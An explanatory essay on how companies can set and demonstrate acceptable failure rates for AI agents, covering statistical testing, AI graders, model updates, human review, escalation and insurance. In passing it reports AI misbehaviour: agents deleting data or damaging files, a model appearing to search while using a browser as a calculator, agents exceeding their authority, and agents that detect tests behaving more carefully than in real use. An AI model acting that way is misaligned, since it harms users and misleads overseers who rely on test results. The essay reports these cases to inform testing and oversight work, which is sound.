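Reweighting can't correct for unrealistic simulated customers. *Lost in Simulation* concludes that language models are unreliable stand-ins for human users when testing agents. A real customer might send a blurry photograph of a receipt, forget which account they used or give up halfway through. τ-bench, like almost all tests of agents, also uses short tasks that a person might finish in minutes, as *Beyond pass@1* (2026) points out. Results on those tasks may be a poor guide to how well an agent would handle an insurance claim that takes several days and dozens of messages.

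Reports from users cover situations that benchmark designers did not think of, but they don't provide a failure rate either. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving and uses an AI model to classify them. It rates 121 of them as severe, meaning the harm was critical or irreversible. That is 3.4% of the reported incidents, not of the tasks agents carried out. Nobody has verified the reports, and people probably report a deleted database more often than a small mistake.

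## How much testing it takes to show that a limit is met

A test measures how often an agent fails on the test cases, but a limit applies to every case the agent will handle. An agent that makes no mistakes in 20 test cases has an observed failure rate of 0%. However, an agent that fails on 10% of cases would also get through 20 without a mistake about one time in eight, so the result is only weak evidence that the true rate is below 10%. The demonstrated failure rate is the highest true rate that is still plausible given the results, and it is always higher than the observed rate. A company can show that its agent meets a limit only if the demonstrated rate is below that limit.

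Many tests are too small to show whether an agent meets its limit. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for retesting agents after changes, therefore allows three verdicts. An agent passes if the whole confidence interval for its success rate is above the required rate, and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. For example, if the required rate is 85%, an agent that succeeds in 45 of 50 trials (90%) would get an inconclusive verdict, because its 95% confidence interval extends down to about 79%.

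### The rule of three

If an agent fails on a share p of cases and the cases are independent, its chance of no failures in n cases is (1 − p)^n. For 95% confidence, testers look for the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The approximation is close even for small tests. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers robot testing, gives exact bounds of 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8% after 50, compared with 15% and 6% from the rule.

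Some accounts of Utah's pilot give a figure of 250 prescription renewals. If all 250 were completed without a failure, they would show that the failure rate is below about 1.2%. If the pilot collected 250 renewals for each of ten drug classes and none failed, the 2,500 renewals would show a failure rate below about 0.12% overall, but only below about 1.2% for each class.

The table shows roughly how many cases a test needs, depending on how many failures occur.

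| Limit | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 475 | 630 |
| 0.5% | 600 | 950 | 1,260 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,750 | 6,300 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,500 | 63,000 |

A test that allows no failures is the shortest, but it rejects many agents that meet the limit. Suppose a refund agent's true failure rate is 0.1%, well within a shop's 0.5% limit. The agent has only a 55% chance of handling 600 requests without a failure. If the shop tests 1,260 requests and allows two failures, the agent has an 87% chance of passing.

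*CORE-RL* (2026) points out that an agent needs far more testing when its failure rate is close to the limit. Showing that the rate is below 0.5% takes about 2,400 test cases if the agent fails on 0.25% of them, and about 14,000 if it fails on 0.4%.

With this kind of test, the shop has to set the number of cases and allowed failures in advance. If it could keep adding cases after each failure until the result looked good enough, a bad agent would get many chances to pass.

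The cases also have to be independent, and repeated runs of one task often are not. Ten runs on each of 30 tasks make 300 trials, but if the agent always gets the same result on the same task, the repeats add no information. Passing all 30 tasks then shows only that the failure rate is below 9.5%.

### Evidence about rare, severe failures

Random testing is a poor way to find very rare failures. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes plain sampling as computationally infeasible for events with probabilities between about one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Testers can do better if they know where a severe failure is likely to occur.

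Suppose an agent pays a bank's suppliers and can pay a fraudster only when a supplier's account details have recently changed. If 1% of payments follow such a change, a random test of 1,000 payments would include about ten of them. The bank could instead test the agent on 1,000 past payments that all followed a change. If the agent handles them all correctly, its failure rate on such payments is below 0.3%, so its overall rate of paying fraudsters is below three in 100,000 payments. A random test would need 100,000 payments, all handled correctly, to show the same. But if the share of payments with changed details rose from 1% to 3%, the upper bound on the overall rate would triple to nine in 100,000.

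If a test mixes hard and ordinary cases, testers have to reweight the results to match real use. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) applies the weights to individual failures. If changed account details appear in half the test cases but 1% of real payments, each failure in those cases counts as 0.02 of a failure.

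Oversampling is one of several ways to look for rare failures, and each depends on a different assumption:

| Method | Example | What it assumes about real use |
|---|---|---|
| Oversampling hard cases | Test 1,000 payments with changed account details | Testers know which cases are hard and how common they are |
| Replaying real conversations | Give a new model messages that customers sent to the old one | Future customers will resemble past ones |
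| Simulated patients or customers | An AI model plays a patient who hides a symptom | Real patients behave like the simulated ones |
| Stress tests | Make the account database return an error | The agent behaves the same way outside a test |
| Fault analysis | List every combination of events that could send money to a fraudster | The list is complete, and testers know how the events are related |

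The best evidence on replaying conversations comes from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had an unreleased model write a new one, then used the results to forecast how often the model would misbehave after release. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the measured rate. The largest error for GPT-5.4 involved using a web browser as a calculator while appearing to search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the large errors seem to have come from differences between the test environment and the real one.

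For behaviours that became at least 1.5 times more or less common, replaying conversations predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for deliberately difficult prompts. Overall, though, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better than assuming the previous model's rates would continue.

The study also asked a model whether conversations were tests. It classified at least 98.9% of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. This is a problem for traditional tests because an agent that can detect that it is being tested may behave more carefully than it will with customers.

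Fault analysis can support a much lower failure rate than testing alone because it multiplies the failure rates of separate safeguards. This works only if the safeguards fail independently, and agents that share a model often don't. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that experiments cannot establish independence at the very low failure rates where engineers most want to rely on it.

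Developers can't deliberately test for a type of failure they haven't thought of, but they can estimate the chance that the next case will reveal a new one. The classic estimate is the number of failure types seen exactly once divided by the number of cases tested. If 12 types each appeared once in 1,000 tests, the chance is about 1.2%. Li and colleagues developed an upper bound on this chance that remains valid even if developers check it after every test. In an experiment based on about 5,000 real coding sessions, it took an average of 3,045 sessions to show that the chance was below 10%. The bound doesn't account for severity, so it can't rule out a very rare but very severe failure.

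### Correcting for a grader's mistakes

Someone has to decide whether each test case was a failure. Experts are slow and expensive, so companies increasingly use an AI model as the grader. The model will miss some failures and flag some correct answers, and the share it flags depends on both:

flagged share = true rate × catch rate + (1 − true rate) × false-flag rate

Rearranging gives a corrected estimate:

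true rate = (flagged share − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses an equivalent formula and estimates the grader's error rates from cases that people have also graded.

Suppose a grader checks 10,000 refund decisions and flags 140, or 1.4%. Earlier checks by staff showed that the grader catches 80% of failures and flags 1% of correct decisions. The corrected failure rate is (1.4% − 1%) ÷ (80% − 1%), or about 0.5%. About 40 of the 140 flagged decisions are real failures, and the grader has missed about ten others.

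When failures are rare, this correction is sensitive to small errors in the false-flag rate. If the true rate were 1.2%, the estimate would fall to 0.25%, and if it were 0.8%, the estimate would rise to 0.76%. To measure the false-flag rate to within 0.2 percentage points, staff would have to grade about 9,500 correct decisions, almost as many as in the whole test. Checking all 140 flagged decisions and a random sample of the rest would take less work. A sample of 3,000 would probably contain about three of the ten missed failures.

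The correction fails completely when a grader flags nothing. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. The automated check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers found 23 defects in them. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the AI grader wrote 114 notes about such defects in the order confirmation or the cart, but it had no suitable category and filed 113 of them under "brand voice". The check that could block a release did not use the grader's marks anyway, and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, did not reply or broke a fixed rule.

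### How well AI graders agree with experts

AI graders seem to agree with experts most when given a specific checklist. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), an automated grader matched the majority of three physicians on 94.5% of 1,296 judgments. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) gave a grader a list of sub-goals for each task and found almost perfect agreement between the grader and people when they judged agents that served simulated users. But a grader that disagrees with experts on 5.5% of judgments is poorly suited to checking a 0.5% limit.

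Broader medical judgments are harder for AI to grade. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) compared AI graders with physicians on five tasks. Every general-purpose model agreed with physicians less often than physicians agreed with each other on at least one task. On decisions about treatment and care, the best model agreed with physicians 84% of the time, compared with 95% between physicians. On emergency cases, it agreed with them 91% of the time, compared with 88% between physicians. A smaller model, trained on two to 46 graded cases per task, equaled or exceeded the agreement between physicians on three of the five tasks. The general-purpose models were GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so newer ones may do better.

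Graders can also be consistently too lenient. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four AI graders approved 14 to 32 percentage points more answers than the stricter of two clinicians. That test had only 50 items, and the AI graders in *PatientAgentBench* (2026) tended to be harsher than clinicians, so it isn't safe to assume that AI graders will be either lenient or harsh. In *PatientAgentBench*, agreement was lowest on clinical safety, where it matters most.

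An AI grader can agree with human experts on one question and still disagree with them on another. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) tested whether AI models gave in to simulated emergency patients. A panel of AI graders agreed almost perfectly with two physicians on which models gave in. But the panel never labelled a reply as avoiding the issue, while one physician did so in 5% of conversations and the other in 11%. A company should therefore check its grader separately on each kind of failure it wants to count.

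The answer can also depend on which experts a company asks. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, describes a grader that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51%.

### What a model update does to earlier evidence

Passing a test shows that a limit is met only for the version tested. Williams and colleagues found 11 cases of hateful content per 100,000 replies in GPT-5, 38 in GPT-5.1, 18 in GPT-5.2 and 39 in GPT-5.4. Some of that variation may come from changes in how people used the models, but the rate measured for one version would still have been a poor estimate for the next.

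Settings tuned to an old model can also fail with a new one. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) replaced a small language model with an even smaller one in a system designed to miss no more than 10% of correct answers. With the old model's settings, the new one missed 16.4%. After recalibration on fresh data, it missed 9.9%.

The safest response to an update is to repeat the whole test. If the supplier of a shop's refund agent updates the model four times a year, the shop would need at least 2,400 graded cases a year to keep showing that the failure rate is below 0.5%. Comparing the old and new versions directly would take even more cases, about 4,700 for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 0.5% to 1%. For medical devices, manufacturers can specify such tests in advance in an FDA change control plan.

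The grader's accuracy may also differ between the two versions. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives an example in which the new version's success rate is two percentage points higher, but the grader is three points less likely to mark its correct answers as correct than the old version's. The new version therefore appears slightly worse than the old one.

### Choosing a trigger

After release, staff can grade a random sample of the agent's work each week. To tell a real problem from an unlucky week, they can use a control chart, which plots each week's failures against an upper line, often three standard deviations above the normal level.

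Suppose the refund agent normally fails on 0.2% of requests, and staff grade 1,000 a week. They will find an average of two failures a week, and the three-standard-deviation rule sets the trigger at seven failures. The table compares this with lower triggers.

| Failures that set off the trigger | False alarms at the normal 0.2% rate | Average delay if the rate rises to 0.5% | Average delay if it rises to 1% |
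|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or more | One every 7 weeks | 1.4 weeks | 1.0 week |
| 5 or more | One every 19 weeks | 1.8 weeks | 1.0 week |
| 7 or more | One every 4 years | 4.2 weeks | 1.1 weeks |

If the agent handles 4,000 requests a week, a 0.5% failure rate means 20 failures a week. A trigger of seven would then allow about 84 failures before the alarm, and a trigger of five about 36. For refunds, five seems sensible, because an unnecessary review every few months is a small burden.

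A weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 93% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year. *Who Drifted* (2026) compared ways to detect changes in an AI grader. When nothing had changed, a common method raised an alarm in 67% of cases on one dataset and 75% on another, while a sequential test, which is designed for repeated checking, did so in 3%.

A simple sequential test for the refund agent starts with a score of 1. Each failure multiplies the score by 2.5 (0.5% divided by 0.2%), and each correct decision multiplies it by about 0.997 (99.5% divided by 99.8%). If the true failure rate is still 0.2%, these changes cancel out on average, and the chance that the score will ever reach 100 is at most 1%. If the rate is 0.5%, the score tends to grow.

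*Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) estimates the delay by dividing the logarithm of the alarm level by the average evidence from each observation. For the refund agent, the estimate is about 2,900 graded requests, or three weeks. But after a long good period, the score will be close to zero and take a long time to recover. Li and colleagues avoid a similar problem in their own test by combining scores that start at different times.

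Each trigger should also have a response that fits its seriousness, much as the Basel zones impose stronger consequences on trading models with more exceptions. The shop might add reviewers after five failures in a week and suspend the agent after ten. It should test the corrected version on new cases before restarting the agent, because the fix may have caused other failures.

### Very low limits and staged release

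Some limits are too low to prove by testing before release. Butler and Finelli considered an aircraft system with a one in a billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Finding and fixing bugs doesn't solve the problem, because the remaining bugs become harder to find. In one program they analysed, finding the last bug that had to be removed would have taken about 340,000 years. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* similarly concludes that only "relatively modest" reliability levels can be scientifically justified.

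A prescription agent has the same problem. If a patient has four renewals a year and the yearly risk of death must stay below one in a million, the agent can make no more than one fatal error in four million renewals. Demonstrating this would take 12 million renewals without a fatal error. A company can run an agent much faster than real time, but physicians would still have to judge the results. At two minutes each, that would take about 200 physicians a year. The company would also have to find 12 million realistic cases.

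The usual reply is that a company doesn't have to prove that an agent meets the limit before release if it expands the agent's use only as evidence accumulates. After n cases without a failure, the company can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3 ÷ n. If the next stage also has n cases, the company should expect no more than about three failures, however large n is.

| Clean cases so far | Demonstrated rate | Cases in next stage | Expected failures at that rate |
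|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 300 | 3 |
| 600 | 0.5% | 600 | 3 |
| 1,200 | 0.25% | 1,200 | 3 |
| 300 | 1% | 30,000 | 300 |

Doubling the total number of cases at each stage takes the agent from 300 to more than 30,000 in seven stages. Going straight to that many cases, as in the last row, could cause 300 failures before anyone knew how reliable the agent was.

This works much better for mistakes with refunds than for mistakes that can kill, as does relying on monitoring instead of evidence gathered before sale. Utah's pilot reduces the risk to its first patients by having physicians approve every renewal in Phase One. The count is meaningful only if each mistake a physician catches is still recorded as a failure by the agent.

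A staged rollout can also expand too quickly. If harm from a wrong prescription takes three months to appear, a renewal from last week can't yet be counted as harmless. Early stages may contain mostly easy requests, and a model update can make much of the earlier evidence obsolete.

Even a well-run staged release would not show that the prescription agent meets its limit on fatal errors. At 20,000 renewals a year, reaching 12 million would take 600 years. The company would also need controls that prevent a wrong renewal from becoming a fatal one.

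## How human review, reversibility and insurance change the tolerable rate

A limit on failures can apply to the agent alone, or to the agent together with the people and software that check its work. An agent that proposes 5,000 wrong payments a year may be acceptable if staff stop 4,500 of them, even if nobody would let it send payments unchecked. The rate of failures that get past these checks is the residual failure rate:

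residual failure rate = agent failure rate × (1 − share caught)

Suppose an agent prepares a million payments a year and gets 0.5% of them wrong.

| Share caught by the reviewer | Residual failure rate | Wrong payments that get through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 5,000 |
| 40% | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 90% | 0.05% | 500 |

The bank can also use the formula to calculate the agent's limit from the failure rate it will accept after review. If that rate is 0.1% of payments, the agent can fail on 1% of them when reviewers catch 90% of its errors, but on only about 0.17% when they catch 40%. The bank therefore can't set a sensible limit for the agent until it knows what share of errors its reviewers catch.

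The share caught has to be a share of all failures, including those that nobody reviews. If staff check only large or unusual payments, which contain 60% of the failures, and catch 90% of the failures in those payments, the share caught is 54%. The formula also leaves out the correct payments that reviewers block by mistake.

A bank is safer if it limits both the agent's error rate before human review and the residual rate after it. If it tracks only the residual rate, the agent can get steadily worse while reviewers work harder to compensate, and the bank will notice only when they fall behind.

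### How often people catch an AI's mistakes

People tend to accept a computer's recommendation even when they have evidence against it, a habit known as automation bias. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in the 48 cases where the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer only 31 times (65%).

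Physicians kept the right answer in 8 of 23 cases when they thought a source supported the AI's wrong answer, and in 23 of 25 when no source seemed to support it. The combined rate of 65% probably overstates the share of AI mistakes that physicians would catch, because it leaves out questions they would have got wrong anyway.

Doctors trained to use AI critically can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. Each diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors whose recommendations were error-free scored 84.9%, while those whose recommendations contained deliberate errors for three of the six patients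 scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only those three patients, scores for those patients fell by about 28 points.

Experience helps people catch an AI's mistakes, but not enough to make them a reliable check. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists were right 45.5% of the time on those 12 and inexperienced ones 19.8%, although both groups were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct.

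Other studies report much lower rates of harm. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), wrong AI advice led pathologists to abandon a correct judgment in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which adopting a wrong AI answer harmed only 0.2% of pathologists' readings. Both percentages are shares of all cases, including those in which the AI was right, so they don't measure how many of the AI's mistakes the pathologists missed. If an AI were wrong in 1% of cases, harm in 0.2% would mean that pathologists had missed a fifth of its mistakes.

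Human review gets the best results when the reviewer can check an answer against a document. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) asked 66 law students to review debt-collection cases in which the debtor had not responded. Half the students saw an AI's recommendations, with quotations from the case files. These students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate than the others and about 26% faster, and they caught most of the AI's mistakes. They also caught 17 of 18 cases in which the creditor had asked the court for the wrong amount, compared with 11 of 18 for students without the AI.

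The students had a checklist and ten minutes per case, while staff at the Los Angeles court that supplied the cases have about four minutes. The court rejected none of the requests in a random sample of 92, although Worledge and colleagues found six with defects serious enough to rule out a judgment. A bank that gives its reviewers two minutes per payment would probably get results closer to the court's than to the students'.

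An agent's work can be harder to review than a single answer, because the mistake may be in a step that looks routine. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent. They ran tests and inspected its output, but often not in a way that would have exposed a hidden fault, and they were about equally confident whether or not they found it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tried a clearer display of the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but were no more accurate. Reviewers' confidence is therefore poor evidence of the share of errors they catch.

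### Volume, time pressure and rare errors

Reviewers miss more errors when errors are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them. Majority votes among seven students missed even more, because adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely when each person is wrong more often than right. A bank could instead let any one reviewer stop a payment, though this would also block more correct payments.

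The students were not checking an AI's work, so the 51.1% figure may not apply to payments. But researchers have found the same effect in radiology and airport baggage screening, and a good agent's failures are far rarer than one in ten. Improving the agent can therefore help less than it seems. If the agent's failure rate falls from 2% to 0.5%, but reviewers catch only 60% of failures instead of 90% because they see so few, the residual rate stays at 0.2%.

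Users can stop reviewing an agent's actions altogether when it asks for approval too often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. Users may catch more mistakes when an agent asks fewer, clearer questions than when it asks about every action.

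*Stuck on Suggestions* found that time pressure didn't change how often pathologists gave in to wrong advice, but it seemed to make their errors larger. A bank that measured only the share of errors its reviewers caught would miss this effect.

Several remedies have some evidence behind them:

- **Decide first.** Clinicians who saw an AI's suggestion before forming their own view deferred to it more, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. Reviewers can record their own answer first, but this takes almost as long as doing the work without the agent.
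- **Practise on more errors.** When Epping and colleagues made half of the practice images cancerous, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the real work, where only 20% were.
- **Plant known errors.** *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends adding them to an agent's output to see whether reviewers notice.

Warnings about AI error seem to be a weaker safeguard. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports an experiment in which people sorted images with help from a simulated AI. On the images where the AI's advice was wrong, people who had been warned made errors 32% of the time and those who hadn't made errors 35% of the time, compared with 4% for people working alone. The warning made more difference after the AI was removed, when the error rate on such images was 15% for people who had been warned and 24% for those who hadn't.

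Planting errors is also the most direct way to measure the share of errors that reviewers catch. If the bank plants 200 wrong payments and reviewers stop 150, the share is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 69% to 81%. But if 10,000 payments contain 50 real errors, planting 200 more raises the error rate from 0.5% to about 2.5%. The higher rate makes reviewers more alert, so the measured share applies only while the bank keeps planting errors. The bank also needs a reliable way to block any planted payments that reviewers miss.

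### Escalation

Escalation lets people spend their time on a small number of difficult cases. Escalating more cases usually reduces the agent's errors but adds delay, cost and work for staff. The table shows illustrative figures for 10,000 refund requests. Staff take ten minutes per escalated request and get 2% wrong, or 4% when the agent escalates half of all requests and staff have to rush.

| Requests escalated | Agent's errors | Staff errors | Total errors | Staff hours |
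|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| 500 | 100 | 10 | 110 | 83 |
| 2,000 | 30 | 40 | 70 | 333 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 200 | 205 | 833 |

The first 500 escalations prevent 90 errors, but the next 1,500 prevent only 40. Beyond some point, the overworked staff make more mistakes than the agent would have. Delay can also do harm when the task is urgent, since a patient who has run out of heart medicine may not be able to wait for a renewal the way a customer can wait until Monday for a refund.

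*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that accounts for a person's fatigue by tracking how many cases they have already handled. In tests, sharing cases between the person and the AI was more accurate than leaving them all to either one. The researchers simulated fatigue instead of measuring it in real staff, so the result supports limiting each reviewer's load but doesn't show where the limit should be.

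How well an agent recognises its doubtful cases can matter more than a small difference in accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, a difference of 960 reviews per 10,000 tasks.

When an agent escalates a case, staff may do better if they don't see its suggestion. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) studied 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right. Where it was wrong, which is where a company would want staff to help, the gain was only 5.3 points and not statistically significant.

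### Limits on authority and reversal

A company can also reduce the harm from failures that nobody catches by restricting what the agent can do. *CredWise* (2026) argues that the system around a credit-risk agent should control which tools the agent uses, which data it can reach and how reviewers see its output. Ordinary software should enforce these limits, because an agent that misreads its instructions may also misread a limit written into them.

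Capping the value of each payment limits the loss from each failure but doesn't make failures less frequent. An agent that can send up to £1,000 at a time and makes 4,000 payments a day could still lose £4 million in a day. The bank would also need a daily cap, perhaps £20,000 in total, on payments to accounts it has never paid before.

A list of permitted actions prevents some failures completely, but only the ones its designers thought of. Bacudo (2026), in *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*, describes a scenario in which an agent misreads approval statuses and pays a supplier twice, or pays for cancelled orders. The supplier then goes into liquidation and the company can't recover all the money. A list of approved suppliers wouldn't help, because this supplier was on it. A rule against paying the same invoice number twice would stop the duplicate payments but not the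 payments for cancelled orders.

A cooling-off period delays an action so that someone can cancel it. Holding payments to new accounts for 24 hours gives a supplier time to report that its details are wrong, but it achieves little if nobody contacts the supplier in that time.

Reversing an agent's action often undoes less than it seems to. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that restoring a system to its earlier state can leave consequences outside that system. For example, a shop can restore a cancelled order in its database, but the customer may already have bought the item elsewhere.

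The next table shows how much reversal can change the tolerable rate for a company that accepts an average unrecovered loss of 10p per task. All the figures are illustrative.

| Failure | Initial loss | Share recovered | Loss left | Highest tolerable residual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund paid twice as store credit | £20 | 90% | £2 | 1 in 20 |
| Bank payment to a fraudster | £2,000 | 10% | £1,800 | 1 in 18,000 |
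| Wrong drug already taken | Possible injury | None | Possible injury | Needs a separate limit on injuries |

The refund agent's limit is 900 times as high as the payment agent's, although the initial loss is only 100 times smaller. The remaining factor of nine comes from being able to get the money back. A 1 in 20 failure rate would still annoy many customers, which this calculation leaves out.

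A wrong prescription is easy to reverse until the patient takes the drug, so the most useful controls come before the pharmacy hands it over.

### How insurance puts a price on failures

Compensation gives the injured person some or all of the loss back and moves the cost to the company, which is usually liable for its agent's mistakes anyway. Insurance then spreads the company's cost over many policyholders. The premium depends partly on the residual failure rate:

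premium = tasks × residual failure rate × average claim ÷ share of premiums available for claims

Suppose the agent prepares a million payments a year, each failure the reviewer misses leads to a £150 claim, and the insurer needs 40% of premiums for expenses, profit and a margin for uncertainty. If the reviewer catches 90% of failures, expected claims are £75,000 a year and the premium is £125,000. If the reviewer catches only 40%, the premium is £750,000. The better reviewer therefore saves the bank £625,000 a year in premiums, and the bank can see this from the insurer's quotes before any failure occurs.

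A supplier's guarantee can have a similar effect. For example, the supplier of a refund agent might promise a shop a failure rate of no more than 0.5% and pay £20 for each failure above it. If the agent fails on 0.8% of 200,000 requests, the supplier owes £12,000. A supplier that refuses to give such a guarantee may know something about its agent that the shop doesn't. But the guarantee gives little protection if the supplier decides what counts as a failure.

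Armilla, an insurance start-up, offers vendors a performance guarantee backed by reinsurers, according to GARP. It also sells liability cover to companies that use AI. Armilla's *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025) explains that a single mistake doesn't trigger a payout. The policy could pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. Because the policy covers deterioration, the insurer could owe nothing for a chatbot that was wrong 5% of the time from the start and stayed that way.

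### The insurance market in 2026

Ordinary business policies have often covered losses from AI because they didn't mention it, but this is changing. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard US policy wording, introduced optional AI exclusions for general liability policies. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that one of them, form CG 40 47, removes cover for injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI. A lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) has seen more and more insurers file with state regulators to use the new exclusions.

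The wording of AI exclusions in insurance policies is broad enough to cause disputes. If a clerk relies on an AI summary and sends a repair crew to the wrong address, the insurer and the policyholder could disagree about whether the damage arose out of AI. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, has warned of "real confusion and uncertainty".

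Cyber insurers have mostly clarified their policies instead of excluding AI, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). But those policies usually pay only after a security event, such as a break-in, so they may not cover an agent that sends money to the wrong account using access its owner gave it. In 2025 a broker told the Financial Times that a $5 million technology policy might cover only $25,000 of AI losses.

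Specialist insurers are trying to cover the AI risks that other insurers exclude. Cowbell's policy, launched in November 2026 for small and medium-sized US businesses, can cover cases where an agent exceeds its authority, acts without a required approval or produces inaccurate output. Harbor, a start-up that raised $10 million in October, wants to monitor a company's agents, block bad decisions and cover the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026).

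These insurers ask about controls as well as accuracy. Bacudo reports that Cowbell assesses how a business monitors its AI tools, how much authority they have and what rules govern their use. According to Fortune (2025), the start-up AIUC combines a standard, independent audits and insurance whose price reflects how safe the system is. Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance* reports that the company, which supplies voice agents for customer support, obtained cover after a certification process with more than 5,000 simulated attacks and failures. Those tests are deliberately difficult, so even a perfect result wouldn't show how often the agents fail on ordinary calls.

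Insurers still price AI agent cover partly by guesswork, because they have few past claims to learn from and one fault can produce thousands of identical claims. Suppose an insurer covers 100 companies, each with a 1% chance of losing £1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects to pay £1 million and has only about a 0.3% chance of paying £5 million or more. If all 100 companies use the same model and fail together, the expected cost is still £1 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance of owing £100 million. Some insurers are therefore discussing exclusions for events in which one model causes losses at many companies. A company that relied on its policy to justify a higher failure rate could find that the policy doesn't cover the worst case.

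### When paying for harm is not enough

A company might argue that its failure rate is acceptable because it compensates everyone it harms. This is fairly convincing for a mistake over a £20 refund, because most customers will have lost very little if the shop finds the mistake itself, pays promptly and adds something for the trouble.

The argument that insurance justifies a higher failure rate is much less convincing when money can't restore what the person lost. A patient who has a stroke after a wrong prescription renewal would not consider a settlement equal to good health, and never agreed to the exchange. The same applies, less severely, to a family whose rent went to a stranger and who got the money back after an eviction notice. This is a reason to limit serious injuries regardless of insurance, as HSE does for deaths at work.

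Customers who never complain also go uncompensated. Their losses don't appear in the insurer's claims record, so a premium based on that record will be too low to discourage the failures that caused those losses.

Insurance can weaken a company's reasons to be careful, since the insurer pays for its mistakes. Cowbell's policy may cover certain fines and punitive damages where the law allows, although both are meant to punish the company. Insurers can limit this problem by charging a deductible and raising the premium after claims. Neither helps much with harm that is severe and very rare, because a company could run a dangerous agent for years before its first claim.

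## Which standard an agent should be held to

A company still has to decide how often its agent may fail, even when compensation and insurance settle who pays for a failure. Regulators, professionals and the public disagree about what to compare the agent with, and whether the company may use the agent can depend on which comparison is chosen.

Suppose a clinic's agent gets 3% of prescription renewals wrong. The clinic's doctors get 4% wrong on average, and its best doctor gets 1% wrong. (These figures are illustrative.)

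| Standard | Would the agent meet it? |
|---|---|
| The same rules as a human worker | The rules set no rate, but the clinic answers for each mistake |
| At least as good as the average professional | Yes |
| As good as the best available alternative | Yes for a patient who would otherwise get no renewal, no for one who could see the best doctor |
| Stricter than for people | No, if the clinic demands half the doctors' error rate |
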